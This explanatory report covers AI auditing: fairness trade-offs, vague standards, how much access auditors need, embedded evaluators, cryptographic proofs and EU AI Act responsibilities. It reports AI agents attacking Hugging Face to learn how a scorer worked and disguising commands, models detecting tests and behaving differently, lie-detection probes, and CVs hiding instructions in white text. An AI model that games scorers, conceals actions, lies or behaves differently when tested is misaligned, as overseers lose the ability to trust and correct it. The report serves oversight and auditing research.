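The developer could try to fix the tool by changing how it selects from group B. To pass the fourth test, the tool would have to select 20% of B's 800 unsuitable applicants, or 160 people, as well as the 160 suitable ones. Only half of its selections from B would then be suitable, so it would fail the second test, and the impact ratio would still be 0.64. To raise the ratio to 0.8, it would have to select 400 people from B. Since B has only 200 suitable applicants, at least half of the 400 would be unsuitable.

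### Why a better tool would not solve the problem

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from a simple equation. Adapted to hiring, it is:

share of unsuitable people selected = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t

Here p is the share of the group that is suitable, v is the share of selected people who are suitable, and t is the share of suitable people the tool finds. The formula gives (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, the results must differ unless the tool never selects an unsuitable person.

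The impact ratio is even harder to reconcile with the other tests. A group's selection rate is p × t ÷ v, so when both groups have the same t and the same v, the ratio depends only on the share of suitable people in each group. In this example it is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. A perfect tool, which selected every suitable person and nobody else, would pass the other three tests and still have an impact ratio of 0.4.

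Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- If the tool gives some applicants a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70% of them are suitable, in each group.
- Suitable people have the same average score in both groups.
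- Unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or both groups contain the same share of suitable people. Even meeting all three approximately requires a situation close to one of those two. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a panel of human recruiters would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

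This conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, and concluded that the tool was biased. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the defendants COMPAS rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both findings. In the county ProPublica studied, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool that met Northpointe's test had to have unequal error rates. An auditor asked whether COMPAS was fair would have had to choose between Northpointe's test and equal error rates.

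These results don't excuse every disparity. The developer could not use them to justify the CV tool finding 80% of the suitable people in group A but only 50% in group B. The results also depend on knowing who is suitable, which is difficult in hiring because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. If the employer bases suitability on managers' biased ratings of past staff, the figures of 500 and 200 are wrong. The impact ratio can be calculated without knowing who is suitable, so it is much easier to audit than the other three measures.

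### Explainability, human oversight and robustness

Even accuracy, which sounds purely technical, involves choices of this kind. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well across the whole population by telling everyone they didn't have it. Developers have to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what result is acceptable. Each choice affects which errors the system makes and who suffers from them.

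For explainability, auditors can use software that estimates how much each input contributed to a result. It might show that a two-year gap in employment lowered an applicant's score by 12 points. The auditor can check whether the developer can produce such an explanation for any score, and whether the explanation changes when someone alters a trivial detail of the CV. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that these explanations can be unstable or misleading, and that auditors should not treat them as proof of why a model failed. The check also doesn't test whether the applicant can understand the explanation and use it to challenge a rejection. Verma and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't specify any techniques for achieving explainability in audits.

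*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) also describes human oversight as hard to test. An auditor can count how often recruiters overrule the CV tool. But if they reverse only 1% of its rejections, the count doesn't show whether the tool is nearly always right or the recruiters are "rubber-stamping" its decisions, as a practitioner in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey put it. The auditor could learn more by planting some strong CVs with wrongly low scores and counting how many of those rejections the recruiters reverse, although recruiters who know about the test may be more careful than usual.

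Auditors sometimes assume without testing that oversight works. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA could be in a crime-scene sample. An analyst must first estimate how many people's DNA the sample contains. In one laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples with five contributors. Its report still claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice when the software's intermediate results looked wrong and run the software again. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, so their tests left out analysts' mistakes in estimating it.

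To test robustness, an auditor could reformat 500 CVs, add typing errors, and check that no score changes by more than five points. A pass would not show how the system handles changes that weren't tested, such as a new type of job or an applicant who hides instructions to the software in white text. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) points out that even minor changes in operating conditions can require very different tests. Making a system more robust can also make it less accurate, fair or explainable, and a robustness score doesn't show how much of these to give up.

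### How "where appropriate" defeats an audit

Frameworks often allow for differences between organisations by adding "where appropriate" or "as necessary" to a requirement, as the AI Act does for human oversight. Suppose a standard tells developers to test hiring tools on older applicants "where appropriate", and the CV tool's developer has not done so. The auditor cannot tell whether the developer ignored the requirement or decided that the test was inappropriate. The developer can always claim afterwards that it decided the test was inappropriate, so almost no evidence could prove a breach.

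Jin and colleagues compared five audit reports on DNA software, more than 280 pages in all, with ASB 018, an American standard for the tests a laboratory should run before using such software in criminal cases. Whenever a requirement was ambiguous, they chose the reading most favourable to the laboratory, and on that reading all five audits complied.

One requirement is to evaluate the "appropriate sample types" for the software's intended use, which a report could meet simply by claiming that its samples were suitable. Another is that the test samples should represent the range of samples the laboratory plans to analyse. None of the laboratories had stated that range, and the standard did not require them to, so nobody could check whether the test samples represented it. Mixtures of DNA from relatives are common in real cases and more likely to produce false matches, yet three of the five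 audits did not specifically test them. The standard was also meant to lead audits to set limits on when laboratories could use the software, but none of the five did.

These gaps can affect trials. A federal court has counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

Jin and colleagues read the standard leniently to find out what its wording permits, but a professional assessor might be stricter. Three of the reports also predate the standard, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. The study shows that the standard gives assessors little basis for rejecting poor audits, but it doesn't prove that they would accept them.

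The researchers recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum activity, and the steps in between. For example, a standard could require the CV tool's developer to test it on every age group that makes up at least 5% of applicants, or to record why it did not and who approved the omission. The developer would keep some flexibility, but an auditor who found neither a test nor a record could report a breach. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires companies to justify the controls they leave out.

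### Making the organisation state and defend its criterion

One reply to the argument against auditing principles is that the organisation can choose the criterion instead of the auditor. The AI Act partly works this way. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that a provider must list the metrics it used to measure accuracy, justify them for the system, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups.

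The developer of the CV tool might write that it aimed to find the same share of suitable people in each group and accepted an impact ratio of 0.4 as a result, and give its reasons. An auditor could check whether the developer had chosen this test before seeing the results and whether the facts behind its reasons were true. A regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could then challenge those reasons. This works best if the developer must also report the tests it failed, because otherwise it could publish only the first two rows of the table.

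Somebody still has to judge whether the justification is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standards to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act. The developer's right to make these choices is also questionable, because it may decide what to sell, but the applicants who bear the consequences had no say in what counts as fair.

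Even a vague principle can be useful inside a company. Raji and colleagues suggest that when formal standards are missing, principles can serve as a "North Star" for internal auditors, who start by asking how a product might fall short of them. Asking "Who could this treat unfairly?" may uncover a problem that no metric covers. An internal auditor can respond by requesting a redesign, but an outside auditor who has to report a pass or a failure needs a more definite criterion.

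### Auditing the reasons

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has proposed requiring one for some frontier training runs. The auditor checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Owotogbe and colleagues propose a similar structure for robustness. The organisation makes a specific claim about how a system will behave, under which conditions and to what standard, and the auditor decides whether the test results, logs and other records support it.

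The claim that the CV tool is fair is far too broad to support. A better claim would be that, for sales jobs advertised in English, the share of suitable men the tool finds and the share of suitable women it finds differ by no more than five percentage points. An auditor could reject this claim if the developer had tested only engineering jobs or an earlier version of the tool. The claim would also lapse when the developer changed the model, so the auditor would know when to check again.

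This method is good at exposing conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and it suits new systems that have no standard test. But an argument can be sound and still concern the wrong thing. A developer could prove its claim about sales jobs even if the tool rejected most applicants with disabilities. The auditor would need a basis outside the argument to insist that it cover disability. The auditor must also decide how much evidence is enough, which takes more expertise than checking a number against a minimum.

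### Setting thresholds by sector

Regulators or standards bodies could instead set thresholds for each sector, so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones. A hospital might tolerate many false alarms from a cancer detector to avoid missing a tumour, while a hiring tool needs a different balance between wrongly rejecting and wrongly selecting people. *Lost in Vagueness* questions whether general standards alone will be specific enough, and notes that the European Commission's request for AI Act standards allows for sector-specific ones.

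A fixed threshold would make audits quicker and let customers compare products. It would also move the choice of values from the company to a body with more right to decide, particularly if affected people took part. Jin and colleagues recommend designing standards with people other than the intended users, because those users tend to want flexibility.

It is difficult to get anyone to set an acceptable error rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and that researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but in April 2026 it was unclear whether any were in development. The standards bodies were working on two reports about accuracy in computer vision and language processing, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues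 doubted that these would settle questions of value either.

Sectors are also broad, so a threshold that suits a supermarket hiring hundreds of cashiers may be useless for a university hiring one professor, where a single decision could change the ratio completely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) proposes that auditors measure the uncertainty in a criterion and use it to guide later changes to the model. This would help with small numbers, but the paper still lists specifying measurable constraints for fairness and safety among the challenges ahead.

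### Deriving requirements systematically

A last approach is to collect what researchers and auditors already know and use an open method to turn it into requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues did this for robustness. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and extracted the passages relevant to auditing. They grouped passages that raised the same concern and merged two groups only if both required the same thing of an auditor. This produced 43 "meta-requirements", so called because they state what any robustness audit should cover but not how to do it. For instance, an audit should state which conditions it excludes, and the organisation should reassess the system when its data or users change.

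The researchers then asked practitioners to rate the list, and 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable. They added a 44th requirement in response to two comments that the list overlooked models and services from outside suppliers. The addition would matter for a CV tool built on another company's language model, because an update by the supplier could change every score.

This method makes an audit less likely to miss an important subject, and anyone can trace a requirement back to the studies behind it. The survey's 81% is weaker support than it appears. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 128 usable responses. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and most had three years or less of experience in assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit. Some requirements also keep wording that causes trouble elsewhere, such as the instruction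 to identify the causes of failure "where relevant".

The researchers deliberately leave metrics and thresholds to be set for each context. They advise standards bodies to specify how a company must support its claims instead of imposing a single test. Past audits can also supply a list of risks to look for. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) draws on audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, and aims to limit the scope of each part of an audit and link each part to legal obligations. But knowing what has gone wrong before is not enough to decide how much risk people should accept.

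The same limit appears in 22 guidelines for people who build AI systems. Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *RAI Guidelines*, drew them from 17 papers and refined them with engineers, researchers and standards experts. They aimed to describe what a team should do and leave open how. For fairness, their example is to evaluate a system across demographic groups with common metrics such as "demographic parity or equalized odds", which mean equal selection rates and equal error rates respectively. When one group has a larger share of suitable applicants than the other, a hiring tool can satisfy both only if it selects unsuitable people as often as suitable ones, which would make it useless.

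## How much access an auditor needs

Even with an agreed criterion, an auditor has to see enough of the system to apply it. An auditor of the CV tool can calculate an impact ratio by submitting CVs and reading the results, but can't learn from this why women score lower or whether the developer knew. Auditors usually ask for more access than this, which companies are usually reluctant to give.

### What each kind of access can establish

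With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and anything in between is called grey-box. Access to training data, documents and interviews is separate, so a company could hand over every design document and still refuse to let the auditor query the model.

| What the auditor sees | What it could establish about the CV tool | What it would leave open |
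|---|---|---|
| Outputs: the final result for each CV | The impact ratio among the CVs submitted; whether a spelling mistake changes a result | Why results differ; whether customers get the same model |
| Output probabilities: how confident the model was in each result | Whether rejected women missed selection narrowly or by a wide margin | What in the CV made the difference |
| Internal activations: the numbers a model's layers produce as it processes a CV | Signs that the model infers an applicant's sex from other details | Where the model learned to do this |
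| Training data | Whether women's CVs were scarce or had biased ratings attached | How the finished model uses what it learned |
| Documents, logs and staff | Who approved the tool, what they knew, and whether the quarterly reviews took place | Whether the tool works as the documents describe |

An auditor who had the model's weights could go further, by running the model independently and altering it to see what changes.

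### Why auditors ask for more and companies resist

Researchers disagree about the minimum access an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite some who consider black-box access the minimum, and others, including Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that it is not enough for a rigorous audit. In one "auditing game", teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. But in another study, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

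Outputs are also weaker evidence if a system behaves differently during a test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently in tests than on the road. A developer could do the same with an AI system. Models also increasingly show signs of detecting tests, so good behavior in a test may not continue afterwards.

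Companies cite trade secrets, privacy and security as reasons to limit auditors' access. Training data may include personal information that the law or a contract forbids them to share. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary query access to work out a model's hidden characteristics, extract its training data, train cheaper models on its answers and get around its safeguards. Deeper access would probably make some of this easier.

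These concerns apply more to some kinds of access than others. Model weights need protection from theft and applicants' CVs are private, but neither concern justifies withholding the minutes of a meeting at which managers accepted an impact ratio of 0.75.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues think that the dispute over access has overlooked two other things an auditor needs, data and computing power. A company that won't let auditors inspect its model might allow more queries instead, so it would help to know how well extra queries can make up for not seeing inside the model.

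They investigated this with simulated audits, in which a small neural network called a probe played the auditor. They varied three things:

- access, from the model's final answer alone to its inner layers, starting with the layer closest to the output
- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make or transcripts it could read
- computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe

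The researchers trained and scored a probe 64 times for every combination of access level and amount of data, with different random choices each time. They then drew lines connecting the combinations that produced equally good audits. If a line connects high access and little data with low access and plenty of data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

For a fairness audit, the researchers trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions about people in two groups. They deliberately gave some models a wide gap between the groups and others a narrow one. The probe had to estimate the gap from a model's answers to between 4 and 100 queries:

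fairness gap = | average prediction for one group − average prediction for the other |

For an audit of false reporting, researchers trained 1,500 similar models and simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer returned either the model's real response or its response to a different input, which the researchers chose to give the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell real responses from substitutes.

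The last audit looked for lies by four existing language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in versions with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model misjudged a statement under those instructions but judged it correctly without them.

The score for the fairness audit was the average error in the estimated gap, so 0.10 means an error of ten percentage points. For the other two, the score was the chance that the probe would rank a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. On that second measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

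| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| False reporting | Score rises by about 0.19 from the least access to the most | Score rises up to about 100 queries per model, then levels off | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
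| Lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one inner layer, then by 0.01 or less for each further layer | Score rises by 0.17 without inner layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 when data are plentiful |

Data and computing power therefore mattered more for fairness, and access mattered more for detecting manipulation and lies. The fairness result makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. If the CV tool really selects 20% of men and 15% of women, an auditor who submitted 50 CVs from each group would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way on that five-point gap, and could not tell it from zero. With 1,000 CVs from each group, the margin would be about three points.

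The opposite was true for false reporting. Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power they had, because a "yes" alone doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, adding the inner layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. That brought the average to only about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although probes with plenty of data did better.

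In lie detection, access to one inner layer made up for having far less data. Probes with one layer and only 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 scored by probes with 3,000 transcripts but no inner layers. Probes with one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. Probes that used only the reply text scored up to 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a level of access that is enough for auditing Gemma might not be enough for auditing Mistral.

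Lie detectors that did well in training often failed on new kinds of lie, which is a problem for auditors because they won't know in advance what kind to look for. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knew the answer when a user had stated a harmful purpose. When Llama and Mistral lied under similar pressure by choosing a different answer from their usual one, the scores were about 0.5. More data often made the detectors slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar lies, and more access did too for some kinds. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned details specific to the original lies.

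#### What simulated audits leave out

The models in the fairness and false-reporting audits took only five numbers as input and learned from invented data, so they were much simpler than a commercial hiring tool. A real auditor could also estimate a fairness gap by subtracting one average from another, so computing power may have mattered in the fairness audit partly because the method involved training a neural network. Some of the published results are the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than an auditor could expect. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

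The simulations also left out weights, training data, documents and interviews, which an auditor would need to find out how a company made its decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest some of these for future work. They mainly recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This seems sensible even if the exact numbers don't carry over. For the CV tool, a bias auditor might do better with 10,000 queries than with the source code.

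### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August to answer seven agreed questions, including how the agents had worked together, what their reasoning was and whether they had tried to hide their actions. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the attack had compromised its security, or how the behavior had arisen in training.

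The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

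The transcripts let the investigators examine the agents' motives, which would have been hard to determine from a test of the model's outputs. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI originally planned for a two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted that this set was incomplete, and for the final visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors should do the same check, because a company that selects the evidence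 can influence the result without hiding any particular document.

However, three people could not read so much material in six days, so they relied on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in free credits. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The original records were not fully reliable either, since in over 7% of the transcripts the agents had deliberately disguised commands, apparently as small experiments.

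OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It limited the public version to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic, where it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would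 not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes its conclusions public but reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

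A reader can therefore see roughly where the gaps are but cannot check the reasoning behind the estimate. This is a serious problem because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have reached a different figure.

The access still produced a finding that outsiders would probably have missed. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees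 with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic could still show the material to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

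The reason Anthropic gave was that competitors might benefit. Byrne has a good answer, which is that a confidential copy would not help them unless someone leaked it. But members of Parliament may struggle to judge technical evidence that METR itself found ambiguous, so a second team of specialists with the same access might be a better check.

### Evaluators inside the company

Working on a company's premises protects its records and lets auditors ask staff what the records mean and request more, as the researchers at OpenAI did. The higher levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* require this depth of access.

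Some companies are now making such arrangements last longer. Examples include OpenAI's embedded assessments and, according to Goyal and colleagues, Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator who stays for months can learn what records exist and observe decisions as people make them, and so relies less on staff to identify the relevant data than one who stays for six days.

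However, a company will admit only a few people on these terms. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, with extensive access, with a large body of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. Their experiments suggest using the two groups for different questions. Outside auditors who can make many queries could test for bias, while embedded evaluators could look for manipulation and undisclosed results.

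Embedding evaluators does not by itself solve the problem of redactions. The company and the auditor could agree before the work begins on what the company may remove, and the auditor could send the full report to a regulator. This would protect commercial secrets from competitors and still let the regulator check the evidence.

### Cryptographic proofs

A company can also prove some facts about a model without showing it to anyone. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues express the statement as:

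C(x, w) = y

For the CV tool, x could be a CV the auditor can see, w the model's secret weights, and y the resulting score. C is the model's calculation, rewritten as a series of additions and multiplications. Some steps don't fit this form, so the company proves that it took their results from a fixed table. The finished proof shows that the company has a set of weights that turns this CV into this score.

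The company also has to commit to one model in advance, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of its weights. Otherwise, it could use a fairer model for the audit than the one it sells.

Such proofs could prevent the false reporting that Goyal and colleagues simulated. A developer that returned the score for a different CV could not produce a valid proof for the CV the auditor sent, so the auditor would not need to see the model's inner layers.

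The main obstacle to proving which model produced a reply has been the amount of computation required. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that generates such proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using them to detect when a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money, and perhaps to help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it can generate proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model at 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second on one H100 chip. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is far too much to prove every reply from a popular chatbot.

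An auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of replies. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system, IMMACULATE, that does this and keeps a cryptographic record of the rest, so that the company cannot alter them later. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 10% to the cost of running the model. If 1% of replies came from an unapproved model, checking 500 random replies would give an auditor a 99% chance of catching at least one.

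Researchers have also designed proofs about how a company trained a model, and proofs that verify fairness metrics without revealing the model or the data. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full zero-knowledge proofs best suited to audits on request, where the auditor needs strong guarantees about a limited number of calculations. Such proofs could work well for an annual bias audit of the CV tool.

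A valid proof could confirm that the approved version of the tool had an impact ratio of 0.85 on one set of 2,000 CVs. It would not show that those CVs resembled the employer's applicants or that 0.85 was good enough. It also would not detect a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because the approved model would still have produced those answers. Researchers at OpenAI read transcripts to learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and a proof could not have shown them the reason.

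## Who is responsible when many organisations build and use one system

The frameworks differ on who must fix the CV tool once an auditor has shown that it disadvantages women. In the table below, a blank cell means that the framework gives that group no particular duties.

| Framework | Developers | Users | Auditors | Policymakers and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Map, measure and manage risks | The same | | |
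| OECD Recommendation and due diligence guidance | Find and reduce harm; remedy their part in it | The same; question suppliers | | Fund research; prepare workers; handle complaints |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | Assess impacts; set and test limits; warn customers | Assess and monitor tools bought from others | Internal reviewers approve impact assessments | |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run an AI management system | The same | Check the management system; give the client no advice | |
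| EU AI Act | Meet the requirements; assess conformity; sign a declaration | Follow instructions; oversee; monitor; tell applicants | Notified bodies assess some systems | Request standards; issue guidelines; police the market |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | | Obtain and publish a yearly bias audit; notify applicants | Calculate impact ratios | Enforce the law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework; obtain a yearly audit | | Report whether the developer substantially complied | Register developers; impose fines |

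Only the AI Act gives duties to all four groups, but its notified bodies don't assess hiring tools. New York's law places duties on the employer, which can stop using a biased tool but usually can't repair it. Illinois's law places duties on the largest model developers, mainly for catastrophic risks. If the CV tool ran on one of their models, the employer could comply with New York's law and the model developer with Illinois's, while the company that designed the tool would have no duty under either.

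NIST and ISO ask much the same of developers and users. This makes their frameworks flexible, but the company that builds a system and the company that uses it may each assume that the other has tested it for bias.

### Tracing a biased rejection back along the chain

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Suppose the CV tool works in a similar way, and its developer doesn't train its own model. In March the model's maker releases a new version, and the developer switches to it. The new version marks applicants down more heavily for gaps in employment. More of the women than the men have taken time out to raise children, so the impact ratio for women at the employer's cut-off falls from 0.90 to 0.75,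 and one woman receives a rejection the same evening.

The applicant knows only that the employer turned her down. The recruiter could have rescued her application if the tool displayed rejected CVs and the recruiter had time to read them.

The employer could have known more, because it has the results from before and after March. It should see the drop in its next quarterly comparison, and could then lower the cut-off or stop using the tool. The AI Act will require the employer to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", according to *Article 26* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. If the developer's instructions don't include comparing men with women, the employer could argue that it monitored everything it was told to.

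The developer knew when it changed models and what the tool was for. Before switching, it could have run both versions on the same CVs and compared the scores. It could also have kept the old version or rewritten the prompt. The AI Act requires the developer, as the provider, to test the tool and look for bias.

The model's maker knew how the new version differed from the old one, but perhaps not that anyone was using it to screen applicants. Schnurr points out that a company with many customers may be unable to monitor everything those customers build. The maker could still have warned customers that the model's judgements had changed and kept the old version available for a few months. The AI Act already requires the maker to give documentation to companies that build on its model.

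Other organisations may be involved further up the supply chain, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a firm that labelled its training data. The OECD's guidance covers them as suppliers, but they are unlikely to have known about this use.

The developer is the most responsible for this rejection because only the developer knew both that the model had changed and that the change would affect job applicants. The employer's share of responsibility grows if it sees the 0.75 and keeps using the system. If the model had stayed the same and the employer had raised its cut-off, the employer would be mainly responsible.

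Connected AI systems can fail even when no single company has made an obvious mistake. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system's provider tested it with the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. An audit of either system alone could miss the problem. The hospital connected the two, so it is probably in the best position to test them together, but the AI Act doesn't clearly require it to.

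### How a user becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out as amended in July 2026:

- **Rebranding.** A company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sold the CV tool as its own would become the provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
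- **Modifying.** A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- **Repurposing.** A company takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose. The CV tool's developer did this when it built a hiring tool on a general-purpose system. An employer that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants would do the same.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. Schnurr describes, as an example, a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer has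 probably become the provider and would need to carry out a new conformity assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its jobs, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off in the vendor's settings. Schnurr thinks any of these could be ambiguous. An employer that lowered its cut-off to improve the impact ratio might worry about taking on a provider's duties, which would discourage the kind of correction the law is meant to produce. The developer can reduce this risk by covering a range of cut-offs in its original assessment, but that would require more testing.

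It is also unclear whether recruiters are repurposing a general office assistant when they use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees, but rank the candidates themselves. If they are, many employers will become providers without having built anything.

A company that only fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one third of the computing power needed to train the original. Few makers of hiring software are likely to reach that threshold.

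### What suppliers have to pass on

When another company becomes the provider of an AI system, the original provider loses that role for that system but must help the new provider. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

The original provider can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a term would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the original provider's help. The original provider might never learn of the change because, according to Schnurr, the company making it has no direct duty to notify them.

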